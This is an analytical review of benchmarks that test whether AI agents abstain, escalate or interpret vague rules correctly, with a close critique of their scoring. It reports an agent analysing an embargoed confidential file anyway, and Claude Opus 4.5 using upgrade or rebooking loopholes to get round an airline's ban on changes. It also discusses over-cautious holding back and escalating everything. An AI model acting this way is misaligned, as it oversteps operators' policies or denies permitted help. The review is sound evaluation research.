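Giving a reason also matters when another program receives the response. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant for merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify, in which a coordinating model passes requests to smaller, specialized models. They trained two of the smaller models to return a category and a short reason for any request those models couldn't handle. The categories were an ambiguous request, missing input, an unsupported function and a request sent to the wrong model. The coordinator can then ask the merchant for the missing input or send a misdirected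 request to another model.

The share of correct responses rose from 68.5 to 78.9 percent. But the training data also contained nearly 13,000 ordinary requests that the models could fulfil, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the reasons.

### Seeing the problem and continuing anyway

Earlier tests of abstention mostly used questions with a single answer, where the worst result is a false statement. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Further training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covers directly.

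*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often leave this out.

The agents in AgentAbstain show a similar pattern. For the three triggers that appear during the work, 74 percent of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant evidence. In 23 percent the evidence never came up, and in 3 percent the agent acted before it could have seen the evidence. In one run, GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis of its contents anyway.

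Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly notice the problem but fail to comply. The figure doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that the text the model received contained the evidence. An agent can receive two conflicting records without comparing them.

Newer results on model size and age are more encouraging. In AgentAbstain, d′ rose from 1.46 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.73 for Opus 4.7, from 1.49 for Gemini 3 Flash to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 for GPT-5.4 to 1.78 for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's newer model barely improved in d′ and leaned further towards acting. The tasks differ from those of Kirichenko and colleagues, so these results don't overturn the earlier finding, but they show that discrimination can improve.

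Instructions can also help an agent that acts too readily. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't.

| Model | Paired accuracy before and after | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% → 62.9% | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% |
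| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% → 58.2% | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% → 51.2% | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% |

When given this paragraph, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the best model in the main comparison. That comparison favors Gemini, since the researchers wrote the paragraph with the eight triggers in mind. A sentence that only permitted the agent to ask or decline raised Gemini's score to 55.6 percent. Opus was already cautious, and both the paragraph and the sentence made it hold back more often when it didn't need to.

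### Objections to the benchmark

Language models wrote the tasks and the environments. GPT-5.4 generated the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and a program confirmed that the intended tool calls worked in the version that called for action. People then reviewed 140 pairs, including 40 rated by people outside the author team. A majority of reviewers accepted 136 of the 140, so bad tasks can't account for most of the gap between 59.5 and 100 percent.

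Debatable reference answers may account for more of the failures on particular triggers. In one task with conflicting evidence, a location log places the user at two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. According to the reference answer, this is impossible for a pedestrian and the agent must report a data error. Some models explained that the user was probably in transit, which is defensible because a car would cover the distance at about 42 kilometres an hour. Liu and colleagues report no results from people attempting the tasks, which would show how often a competent person agrees with the reference answer.

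Generated environments are also tidier than real ones because only the agent changes them during an episode. A test never includes, say, a warehouse worker loading the lamp onto the van while the agent is working.

Each model ran each task once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 points on paired accuracy. When the whole test was repeated, GPT-5.5 scored 52.6, 53.5 and 55.1 percent, so its total is fairly stable, but its results on individual tasks are less so. Of the 251 pairs with three usable runs, GPT-5.5 passed 113 (45 percent) in all three, failed 88 in all three, and passed the other 50 once or twice. The 45 percent figure is the relevant one for a company that needs the right decision every time. Kimi K2.5 passed only 20 percent of its pairs in all three runs.

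The software around the model, called the harness, also affects scores. Opus scored 64.1 percent in a different harness, though Liu and colleagues also changed the service that supplied the model. Kimi's score rose by almost 12 points when only the harness changed.

The prompt for the model judge, GPT-5.4, states whether the agent should act or abstain before it shows the agent's message. The prompt includes a warning that this label may be wrong, but seeing the label could still bias the judge towards it and raise scores on both versions of a pair. Liu and colleagues found that telling the judge which trigger a task contained changed about 1.5 percent of verdicts, but they don't report a separate test of including the expected behaviour.

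The best evidence for GPT-5.4's reliability as a judge is that it disagreed with the majority of human raters on only 6 of 280 messages. Two other judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92 to 97 percent of the messages, but they used the same prompt, so they could share its bias. The scores also changed with the judge. Gemini's paired accuracy was 55.1 percent under Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64.2 percent under GLM-5, and Opus ranked above Gemini under Haiku.

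Judging may be harder with real requests. Xie and colleagues used a judge on production data from Shopify, and it matched the experts' verdicts 88.3 percent of the time. But it had to assess whether the whole response was correct, which is harder than recognizing a refusal.

### Questions that historians have left open

Evaluators can also take tasks that can't be settled from a field where experts have tried and failed to settle them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *When Names Cross Scripts*, did this with people from the Mongol world, whose names appear in different languages and scripts. Each question presents two mentions of a name and asks whether they refer to the same person. The model can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous", and "ambiguous" counts as an abstention.

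The main part of the benchmark has 396 pairs of names with known answers, half "same" and half "different". For 160 of these pairs, Chen and Zhang wrote short descriptions based on the historical sources, with details such as dates, relatives and offices. Evaluators can therefore test a model on the same question with weak and with strong evidence.

Five of the test questions involve different people with the same name, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, none of the five models answered any of these questions correctly. With the descriptions, 24 of their 25 responses were correct and the other was an abstention. The names-only scoring has a weakness, because identical names alone don't establish that the people are different. "Ambiguous" would be a sensible response, but it doesn't match the reference answer.

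More evidence didn't always help. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly distinguished the two people in each of ten pairs when given only their descriptions. When also given their names, it labelled each pair as one person, following the names over the conflicting descriptions without expressing any doubt.

A separate set contains ten questions that experts have left unresolved. Answering "same" or "different" to one of these is over-resolution, which means settling a question that the evidence leaves open. A model that always chose "ambiguous" would never over-resolve, but it would get all 396 ordinary pairs wrong, so an evaluator needs the results from both sets.

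These ten questions have an advantage over AgentAbstain's generated tasks because their uncertainty comes from historical scholarship rather than from a change made for the test. But the prompt states that scholars haven't settled the identity and that the model doesn't have to choose. Chen and Zhang therefore call this a sanity check of whether models can use the option to abstain, not a test of whether they recognize an open question unaided. The sample is also so small that a model that abstains on 74 percent of such questions would have about a 5 percent chance of abstaining on all ten.

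## Rules that support more than one decision

Historians can't settle those ten identities because the evidence is incomplete. A question can also stay open when an agent has all the evidence, because the rule it has to apply is vague. Amazon's return policy, for example, accepts items in "unused condition". *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) points out that this clause can lead to different but defensible conclusions about the same item.

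Suppose the online shop has the same rule, and a customer wants to return a desk lamp that she switched on once to see how bright it was. The agent could defend at least three decisions:

- **Refund.** "Unused condition" describes the state of the lamp, which looks and works like new. Nobody can judge a lamp's brightness without switching it on.
- **Refusal.** "Unused" ordinarily means never used, and the customer says that she used it.
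- **Escalation.** The shop has never explained the phrase, so the agent should pass the case to somebody with the authority to decide.

Asking the customer won't help, because she has already told the agent everything she knows. The answer depends on what the shop wants its rule to mean.

### Four ways to score the decision

An evaluator can score the agent against one reference answer, a set of acceptable answers or the decisions of human staff, or can grade the agent's reasons. To compare the first three, suppose 60 percent of the shop's experienced staff would refund the lamp, 25 percent would refuse and 15 percent would escalate. The table gives average scores over many runs of this episode.

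| Agent | Reference answer is "refund" | All three decisions acceptable | Share of staff who agree | Distance from the staff's split (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.245 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.945 |
| Always escalates | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.145 |
| Varies in the same proportions as the staff | 0.60 | 1 | 0.445 | 0 |

Scoring against a single reference answer rewards agents that read the rule the way the task's author does. This method takes the least work, since each task needs only one label and a program can check the result. An agent can raise its score by learning which way the author leans, for example by refunding everything if the author is lenient. The method also penalizes competence, because a randomly chosen member of the shop's staff would get only 60 percent. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends using only tasks on which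 two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and refining the rest. That makes scores easier to trust, but a benchmark without any contested rules can't show how an agent handles them.

Scoring against a set of acceptable answers rewards the agent for staying within what the rule allows. An agent that refunded the lamp twice would fail. But an agent can get full marks without reading the case by always picking an outcome that belongs to nearly every set. An agent can also refund one customer, refuse another who has an identical lamp, and pass both times. Building the sets takes several experts per task, and they have to argue about the borderline outcomes.

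If an evaluator scores each decision by the share of human staff who agree with it, the agent does best by always choosing the most popular decision. If the score is the distance between how the agent's decisions split and how the staff's do (here, the sum of the squared differences), the agent does best by randomly treating identical customers differently. A better design has the agent make one decision and separately forecast how the staff would split, with a Brier score for the forecast and, as before, a constant forecast as the baseline. This is the most expensive option to build, because estimating the staff's split with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 staff decisions per task, or 4,000 for a benchmark of 40 tasks.

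Grading the justification rewards an agent that cites the right clause, applies it to the facts and acknowledges the other reading. This method allows any defensible outcome, but an agent could choose an outcome for a bad reason, such as how angry the customer sounds, and then write a good argument for it. One safeguard is to change only the customer's tone and see whether the decision changes too. The evaluator also needs a rubric, a model judge and enough human ratings to check the judge.

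### Returns without a right answer

DRIP-R, published in May 2026, mainly grades justifications. Borkakoty and colleagues had a language model search Amazon's return policy for ambiguities, and two experts checked its findings. Some ambiguities are vague words such as "unused". Others come from lists of conditions or from rules with no stated consequence. For example, returns should include tags, seals and original packaging, but it is unclear whether missing one of these rules out the return or only reduces the refund. Customers also must not combine items from different orders in one return, but the policy doesn't specify what happens if they do.

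Another model wrote 500 return requests that depend on these ambiguities, and the researchers narrowed them down to 40. In one, a customer wants to return headphones she tested for two hours, a wall adapter she used once and an unopened laptop cover, after Amazon had warned her about abusing the return service. The researchers paired each request with 10 customer personas, for a total of 400 scenarios. A conversation can end in a full refund, a partial refund, a refund by gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to a human, or the customer giving up. No outcome is treated as the only correct one. Model judges use a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how well the policy supports the agent's statements and final decision, as well as other qualities such as message length.

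All four models tested reached the same outcome in 4.2 percent of the scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3 percent. To measure each model's consistency, the researchers ran 98 scenarios three times. The table shows how often two runs ended in the same outcome.

| Runs compared | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B with itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 with itself | 34.2% |
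| GPT-OSS-120B with itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.6-35B | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 | 21.1% |

Borkakoty and colleagues compare the self-agreement figures with the 4.2 percent for all four models, but four models have more chances to disagree than two runs do. The pairs of models in the table give a fairer comparison and show a smaller gap. GPT-4.1 even agreed with Qwen more often than GPT-5 agreed with itself. Two outcomes drawn at random from all four models' decisions would match about 20 percent of the time, so GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed about as often as chance would predict.

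The researchers' choice of tasks probably lowered these figures. They ran one model three times on 60 candidate tasks, kept the 35 on which its answers varied, and added 5 on which they didn't. The simulated customer's messages also varied between runs, so some of the differences come from the conversation rather than the agent's reading of the policy.

Overlapping labels can add to the apparent disagreement. When the researchers repeated the test with an airline's policy, GPT-5's outcome changed between runs in 46 of 100 scenarios. After they merged outcomes that meant nearly the same thing, the number fell to 23.

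### Who gets the refund

The researchers designed the tasks so that the customer's personality does not affect which outcomes are defensible, but it still affected the results slightly. Extraverted and neurotic customers got outcomes that favoured them over the company, while agreeable customers got outcomes that favoured the company. The strongest correlation, for neuroticism, was 0.109, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. Refusal rates for female and male personas were almost identical, at 17.6 and 17.4 percent.

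The agent's own persona mattered more. In all four models, an agent told to be direct refused most often and one told to be very helpful refused least often. The very helpful agent was partly following instructions, since its description allows it to bend small rules and make exceptions. A company can therefore change how its return policy is applied by changing the tone it asks for. An evaluator should test an agent with the persona the company will use.

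### Real ambiguity or an unreliable scale

DRIP-R's weak point is its ratings. Three experts rated 15 conversations, with two experts rating each one. The two gave the same rating 23 percent of the time and were within one point 72 percent of the time. Borkakoty and colleagues take the low exact agreement as a sign that the tasks are truly ambiguous, and the 72 percent as a sign that the experts agreed on the general direction.

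Chance could explain much of both figures. Two people who picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random would agree exactly 20 percent of the time and come within one point 52 percent of the time. If they picked only from 3, 4 and 5, they would come within one point 78 percent of the time. The researchers also report an average weighted kappa of 0.04 for the experts. This measure gives partial credit for near misses and, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

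The policy's vagueness can't easily explain this. If refund and refusal are both defensible, two careful experts should rate either decision as well supported by the policy. The average also covers qualities that have little to do with the policy, such as whether the agent's messages were too long. With only five conversations for each pair of experts, the estimate is rough, but it suggests that the scale is unreliable.

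A separate exercise, which used no rating scale or model output, gives better evidence that the tasks are truly ambiguous. Experts read 10 of the tasks and ticked every outcome that a customer service agent might plausibly choose. On average, 4.1 outcomes per task were plausible, and the experts disagreed about at least one outcome in 9 of the 10 tasks. This supports the claim that the policy leaves these cases open, though the exercise covered only 10 tasks and a handful of experts. Accepting every plausible outcome would also make the scoring lenient, since an agent choosing at random would be right more than half the time.

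When asked which of the seven outcomes a conversation had ended in, the model judge, GPT-5.4, matched the human label in only 14 of 25 conversations (56 percent). The vagueness of "unused" doesn't explain these errors, because what the agent did is on record. The errors cast doubt on the judge's ratings of whether the policy supports an outcome, since a judge that misidentifies the decision can't reliably assess the reasons for it. They don't affect the figures on disagreement between models, which use the outcome each agent declared.

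Absolute ratings also depend heavily on the judge. For adherence to the policy, a Mistral judge gave an average rating of 4.63 out of 5, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2.6. The three judges ranked conversations broadly similarly, so the ratings are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model is good enough.

Clear cases would help to separate the two explanations. If experts agreed about a lamp still in its sealed box and one with a broken shade, but disagreed about a lamp that the customer had switched on once, the rule would be the likely cause of the disagreement. If they also disagreed about the clear cases, the scale would be at fault. DRIP-R has no such cases, because every task is ambiguous by design. The closest test gave the agents a clarified policy in 80 scenarios, which raised adherence ratings by 0.26 points. DRIP-R doesn't report whether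 the models' decisions also converged, which would be stronger evidence that the wording had caused the disagreement.

### Settling the reading in advance

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, May 2026) takes the opposite approach. It tests agents that talk to customers and employees by phone, using 213 scenarios from an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel department and an IT help desk. Each simulated caller follows a decision tree that fixes what the caller wants and will accept, so every scenario has one expected final database.

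The policies also settle some conflicts between rules. Under the airline's rules, a passenger with a basic economy ticket pays 75 dollars for a voluntary change and 199 dollars for a same-day change. A request to fly later today fits both categories, so the policy classifies any change to a flight leaving today as a same-day change. The only correct fee is then 199 dollars.

A model judge then checks whether the agent stayed faithful to its instructions and information. It looks for five faults, which are invented tool inputs, misreported tool results, policy violations, made-up information and failing to disambiguate. An agent fails to disambiguate when it goes ahead on ambiguous or contradictory input from the caller without asking for clarification. The judge rates each fault from 1 (serious) to 3 (no problem), and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating. An agent that guesses which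 booking a caller means therefore can't make up for it by being accurate elsewhere.

The judge's instructions also specify how to interpret certain rules. If a rule requires the agent to get confirmation before acting, the agent must wait for the caller's answer after looking something up and before making a costly or irreversible change. Telling the caller afterwards doesn't count. Like a reference answer, this rewards agents that use the intended interpretation, but one sentence covers a whole class of cases.

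Doubtful cases still have a large effect on the results. A rating of 2 covers minor or ambiguous problems and counts as a pass. Under this rule, the pass rate for faithfulness across the 12 systems tested is 56.4 percent. If only a 3 passed, the rate would be 24.4 percent.

People agreed far more about these EVA-Bench ratings than about those in DRIP-R. Two linguists who rated faithfulness had a weighted kappa of 0.74, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.84. The comparison is somewhat biased in EVA-Bench's favor because the linguists saw the assessments of three candidate judge models while rating. Still, the gap suggests that detailed definitions make a rating more reliable.

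EVA-Bench's disambiguation rule covers only unclear callers, so it wouldn't show how an agent handles a vague phrase in the company's own policy. An evaluation can also be unfair if only the judge is told how to interpret a rule. For example, an agent told to confirm critical details might reasonably take a caller's exact request as confirmation, but the judge would still mark it down. The evaluator can avoid this by giving the agent the same definition as the judge. An agent could exploit the disambiguation rule by asking callers to clarify everything, but EVA-Bench separately scores how efficiently the conversation moves forward, and that score penalizes vague and repetitive questions.

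### A gap in an airline's policy

Even when a rule looks settled, an agent can find a reading that its author missed. Anthropic saw this when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench, where the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and the reference answer is to refuse them. In their 2026 guide for developers, Mikaela Grace and colleagues at Anthropic write that the model found a loophole in one such task. They say it "failed" the test as written but gave the user a better solution.

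Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, describes two workarounds. In one, the agent cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a modification. In the other, it first upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed. It then changed the flights, which the policy allows for every ticket except basic economy. It could move the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards.

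Anthropic's verdicts on this behaviour differ. The launch announcement, quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card describes it more critically, as a way to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. The disagreement is about whether the airline banned a method or a result. A customer who pays for a better cabin and keeps it has arguably bought the right to change flights. This argument is weaker if the agent then returns her to basic economy, because the ban would no longer have any effect.

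In this case, scoring against the reference answer would fail the agent, and so would scoring against a set of acceptable answers, unless the author had thought of the upgrade. A judge grading the justification might well pass the agent, since it can cite a clause for every step. Asking airline staff what they would do seems the most informative method, because they know what the ban is for, but nobody has reported doing so.

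Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent modifications by any route. The model could evidently follow the stricter rule once it was written down, so the failed episodes were poor evidence that it couldn't follow policy. Anthropic submitted corrections for these and other faults in the airline tasks and advised against using the original version to compare models.

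The behaviour described in the system card may also be unfair. Anthropic attributes it to empathy, and in one episode involving a death in the customer's family, the model's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". If an agent looks for loopholes only when the story is sad, customers with the same ticket get different treatment. An evaluator could check this by giving the agent the same request with and without the bereavement.

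### Escalating every case

Passing every contested case to a human seems safe, because the agent would neither refuse a customer who deserves a refund nor use a loophole that the airline wanted closed. Liu and colleagues similarly expect an agent to hold back when its instructions conflict.

Some scoring methods would encourage agents to escalate too often. In DRIP-R, experts agreed most often that escalation and full refund were plausible outcomes, and the paper calls these the most "default" choices. Conversations that ended in escalation also received ratings at or near the top for policy support, while those that ended in a refund were rated lower. An agent trained on either a set of acceptable answers or the judge's ratings could learn to escalate without reading the request. The models tested had not learned this, since they escalated only 16 percent of the time.

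The earlier rule for clarification requests shows when escalation is worthwhile, with a manager in place of the customer. Let p be the chance that the manager would approve the agent's preferred decision, L the penalty for a wrong decision and e the cost of escalating. If the manager's decision settles the matter, the agent should escalate when

e < (1 + L)(1 − p).

When L = 1 and e = 0.3, suppose the agent favours a refund for the lamp and the manager is 60 percent likely to agree (p = 0.6). The manager's decision is worth 0.8, which is more than e, so the agent should escalate. If the lamp is still in its sealed box and p is 0.99, the decision is worth 0.02, which is less than e, so the agent should refund the lamp without escalating.

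The volume of requests also matters. Suppose the shop gets 100 return requests a day, 10 of them contested, and a manager needs five minutes for each. Escalating only the contested ones takes 50 minutes, while escalating all 100 takes more than eight hours. An agent that escalates everything does little more than forward messages. Delay can also hurt the customer, such as when her flight leaves before anyone reads the case.

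The airline policy in EVA-Bench limits when the agent can transfer a caller to a person. The agent should offer a transfer if the caller asks for a person, the case needs an exception beyond the agent's authority, a complaint remains unresolved after two attempts, or the system has a technical fault. It must wait for the caller to accept before making the transfer. An agent that transferred every caller would fail the tasks that require database changes, because it would leave those changes undone.

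An evaluator who wants to allow escalation in contested cases can do the same by mixing contested cases with clear ones and deducting e for each escalation. The evaluator should also grade the message to the manager. A useful message gives the facts, the clause and both readings of it, whereas "Customer wants a refund" leaves the manager to investigate the case again. The manager's ruling can serve as a precedent. If the manager decides that switching a lamp on once doesn't count as use, and the agent has that ruling when the next such lamp comes back, the case is no longer ambiguous and the agent should refund the customer without asking.

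## Whether ambiguity should lower confidence in a benchmark

The return requests in DRIP-R are contested on purpose, and the scoring allows for this. In a benchmark that accepts only one reference answer per task, an agent may lose points just because it read a vague rule differently from the annotator, the person who wrote that answer. The argument for trusting such a benchmark less has three premises and a conclusion:

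1. A score measures how often an agent's results agree with the reference answers.
2. On some tasks, another answer is as defensible as the reference answer.
3. On those tasks, whether the agent passes depends on which defensible answer the annotator chose.
4. The score is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it would be if every task had only one defensible answer.

### Testing the premises

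A score measures agreement with reference answers if the benchmark compares each result with a single answer, as τ-bench does with its expected database, but not if graders assess the agent's reasons or accept several outcomes. Software benchmarks make the comparison indirectly, by running hidden tests on the agent's code, and these tests may require more than the task description does.

For each benchmark, somebody has to establish that another answer is equally defensible by reading the rule and showing that its text supports both answers. Disagreement among people, such as the students who labelled DelegationBench with only moderate agreement, is not enough evidence, because people also disagree when they are careless or the labels are unclear.

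The annotator's choice of reading doesn't always determine whether an agent passes. Two readings can lead to the same action, the tools can block one of them, or the agent can fail for an unrelated reason.

One objection to this conclusion is that working out what a rule's author meant is itself an ability. A shop, for example, would prefer an agent that interprets "unused" the way the shop does. The objection is a good one if the annotator speaks for the shop and is consistent, but it fails if annotators interpret the same wording in opposite ways, because the agent then has no stable intention to detect.

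### Deliberate and unnoticed ambiguity

The argument applies only to ambiguity that the annotator overlooked. AgentAbstain and HiL-Bench deliberately include gaps where the agent should ask or hold back. An agent that guesses makes the mistake the benchmark is designed to catch, so these tasks make the score more informative.

This holds only if people have confirmed that the agent should ask or hold back. AgentAbstain's task about a user in two places at once shows that the reference answer can be debatable even when the ambiguity is deliberate.

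### Noise and bias

Unnoticed ambiguity can make scores less repeatable, or it can favour agents that resolve doubt in a particular way. Suppose 7 of 50 tasks have two defensible answers, but the grader accepts only one. An agent that picks between them at random loses 7 percentage points on average. Its score also varies between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, which falls to 1.3 if the evaluator averages four runs. All agents that pick at random lose the same amount on average, so their ranking relative to each other stays roughly right.

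Suppose an agent always takes the cautious reading, and the annotator took the bold one on all seven tasks. The agent loses 14 points in every run, and neither repeating the test nor adding tasks by the same annotator would correct this. If the annotator was sometimes cautious and sometimes bold, the agent matches the annotator on some tasks and loses points on others. Adding tasks would then even out the result, but rerunning the same tasks would not.

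### An audit of an airline's and a shop's rules

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, September 2026) examines Tau2-Bench, which has 50 airline and 114 retail tasks, for unnoticed ambiguity. In the first of two stages, Cao examined only the policies, checking whether each clause covers the situation, settles borderline cases, combines clearly with other clauses and avoids unstated assumptions. A language model suggested possible problems, and Cao decided which were real.

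Cao then studied the tasks that agents had failed. Cao counted a task as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was unclear or did not address the situation, and a competent employee could have defended the same decision. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 had each attempted every task four times, for 1,968 runs in all.

Cao sorts the gaps into five kinds.

| Kind of gap | What is wrong with the policy | Example from the airline |
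|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | It is silent about a situation | May the agent cancel and rebook a ticket that it may not change? |
| Silence on an edge case | It covers the topic but not a borderline case | Can a delayed customer who keeps her booking get compensation? |
| Implicit precondition | It relies on a term that it never defines | Does "within the last 24 hours" include exactly 24 hours? |
| Compositional ambiguity | It allows two steps but doesn't mention doing one after the other | May the agent upgrade a ticket and then change the flights? |
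| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give opposite instructions | No confirmed case |

The only possible example of conflicting clauses came from a task whose reference answer was wrong under every reading of the policy. Cao excludes such tasks because the error is in the answer key.

The airline policy had 15 gaps and the retail policy had 2. Five of the airline gaps affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks, while the retail gaps affected no retail tasks. One retail gap is that the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. The cancellation tool accepts only orders marked "pending", and a modified order has a different status, so no agent can cancel it even if it reads the policy as allowing cancellation.

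The airline's tools don't check whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to decide. Cao suggests that complex rules are harder to build into tools, which leaves more room for ambiguity to affect the results. The airline has both the more complex policy and the weaker checks, so a comparison of two domains can't separate their effects.

The compensation rule caused some of the clearest failures. The airline may give a certificate to a customer who complains about a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The wording could mean the customer must change or cancel first, or it could just describe the usual order of events.

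In one task, the reference answer was a 150-dollar certificate with no change to the booking, and all 12 runs failed. GPT-5 withheld the certificate in three of its four runs. In the fourth, it treated a flight change as a requirement for the certificate, so it changed the flights and then issued the 150-dollar certificate. That run failed because of the flight change.

The models succeeded in 37 percent of runs on the affected tasks and 51 percent on the other airline tasks. GPT-5's success rate was 32 percentage points lower on the affected tasks, and the other two models' rates were each about 5 points lower. Cao also calculated the variance of each model's four results on a task, which is 0 if all four agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. The average variance was 0.110 on the affected tasks, 1.62 times the average of 0.068 on the others.

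The reference answers don't strongly favour either caution or action, since three of the seven require the agent to hold back and four require it to act. Cao describes Kimi as the most cautious of the three models and GPT-5 as the most willing to try workarounds, but neither tendency is right for every task.

### Objections to the audit

The two comparisons probably overstate the effect of ambiguity. Cao confirmed affected tasks by examining failures, so any task that all 12 runs passed went into the comparison group, which raises that group's success rate and lowers its variance.

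Seven tasks and three models are also a small sample. If every run were independent, GPT-5's drop of 32 points would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points, and the other two drops could easily be due to chance. The real margins are wider because four runs of the same task tend to have the same result.

The affected tasks might simply be harder. Cao argues against this because extra difficulty should hurt the strongest model least, yet GPT-5 lost the most. But all models score close to zero on nearly impossible tasks, so the model that usually scores highest drops the most. Stronger evidence against the difficulty explanation is that GPT-5 scored 11 points below Kimi on these seven tasks, though it led by 16 on the others. With only 28 runs per model on the affected tasks, however, that reversal could be chance.

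Some failures were unrelated to the policy. On the two compensation tasks whose reference answer was a certificate, seven of Kimi's eight runs ended in tool errors or missing data.

One person made the classifications. Cao published the decision rules so that others could repeat the process, but doesn't report how often a second auditor agreed.

The individual cases are more convincing than the averages because readers can check them against the policy. For example, one customer asked to change a basic economy booking, and the policy's wording can be read either way on whether upgrading would allow the change. GPT-5 and Mistral concluded that it would, while Kimi concluded that it would not.

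### Tau3-Bench and the unchanged policy

Further evidence comes from Sierra, the company behind Tau2-Bench, which released Tau3-Bench with fixes to the original tasks. Users suggested many of these fixes. Cao compared the task files and found that Sierra had changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones. If Sierra had picked 29 tasks at random, it would have included all seven only 1.6 percent of the time. But both reviews probably focused on tasks with suspicious failures, so some overlap was likely anyway.

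Sierra reversed the reference answers on compensation without changing the wording of the airline's policy. In the two tasks that had required a certificate, the customer now won't change or cancel the booking, and issuing the certificate is wrong. An agent that withholds it, as GPT-5 mostly did, would now be correct. The original annotator and the maintainers evidently read the same policy sentence in opposite ways, so an agent could hardly have inferred the intended reading.

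Cao's sharpest criticism concerns the upgrade workaround that Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 4.5 use. In one Tau3-Bench task, the customer asks for an upgrade and then a flight change, and the agent should carry out both. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should refuse the flight change. Cao calls these contradictory answers to the same policy question.

The contradiction is milder than that, because a single rule, "use this route only if the customer asks for it", fits both tasks. The policy is still at fault for omitting this rule, and Cao recommends adding a similar sentence. Without it, an agent can't tell whether it may suggest an upgrade to a customer who would gladly pay for one, so a new task with such a customer would raise the same dispute again.

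### Bounds on the scores

An evaluator who doesn't know which reading is right can still calculate the range of possible scores. GPT-5 passed 111 of its 172 runs on the 43 unaffected airline tasks and had 28 runs on the affected ones. Its overall score is 55.5 percent (111/200) if all 28 count as failures and 69.5 percent (139/200) if they all count as successes.

| Model | Original score | All seven tasks failed | All seven tasks passed | Seven tasks dropped |
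|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.0% | 55.5% | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 47.5% | 41.5% | 55.5% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% | 40.7% |

Each range is 14 points wide because 14 percent of the tasks are affected. GPT-5's lowest possible score equals Kimi's highest, so Kimi could not come out ahead however the seven contested tasks were settled. Kimi's and Mistral's ranges overlap, so their order could depend on those tasks.

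If a share f of the tasks is contested, a model can't fall behind as long as its lead on the other tasks is at least f/(1 − f). With f = 0.14, the required lead is 16.3 points, which is GPT-5's lead over Kimi. If 20 percent of the tasks were contested, that lead would not be enough, because the model would need 25 points.

Dropping the contested tasks gives a single number for each model, but it assumes that the model would do as well on those tasks as on the rest. The bounds are wide because they avoid this assumption and allow for extreme outcomes, such as a ruling that every GPT-5 run was wrong and every Kimi run was right.

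Reading the records narrows these ranges. Seven Kimi runs ended in tool errors or missing data and would fail under any interpretation of the policy, so Kimi's upper bound drops to 52 percent, clearly below GPT-5's lower bound. If the evaluator accepts every defensible answer, including the reference answer, all existing successes still count, and GPT-5's range becomes 60 to 69.5 percent.

### Repeatability in theory

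Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats tasks with several legitimate outputs mathematically. The paper, from July 2026, defines a task's reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone sees the task, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the task description X removes. R* is 1 when the description determines the output and below 1 when more than one output is legitimate, such as a refund and a refusal.

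Majumdar then considers a benchmark in which the reference answer is a random draw from the legitimate outputs, and only an exact match counts. Each model's score is its long-run average plus noise. If σ² is the variance of the long-run averages across models and τ² is the variance of the noise, the correlation between the models' scores in two independent runs is

σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If R* is below 1 and every model has some chance of matching, then τ² is above 0 and the correlation is below 1, so the scores are not perfectly repeatable.

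The proof doesn't establish how large the effect is. Suppose the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and each answer has about an even chance of matching. The correlation is then about 0.67 with 50 tasks and 0.995 with 5,000. The proof doesn't show that rankings are unstable at practical benchmark sizes, as Majumdar concludes, because the correlation can be slightly below 1 even if the ranking never changes.

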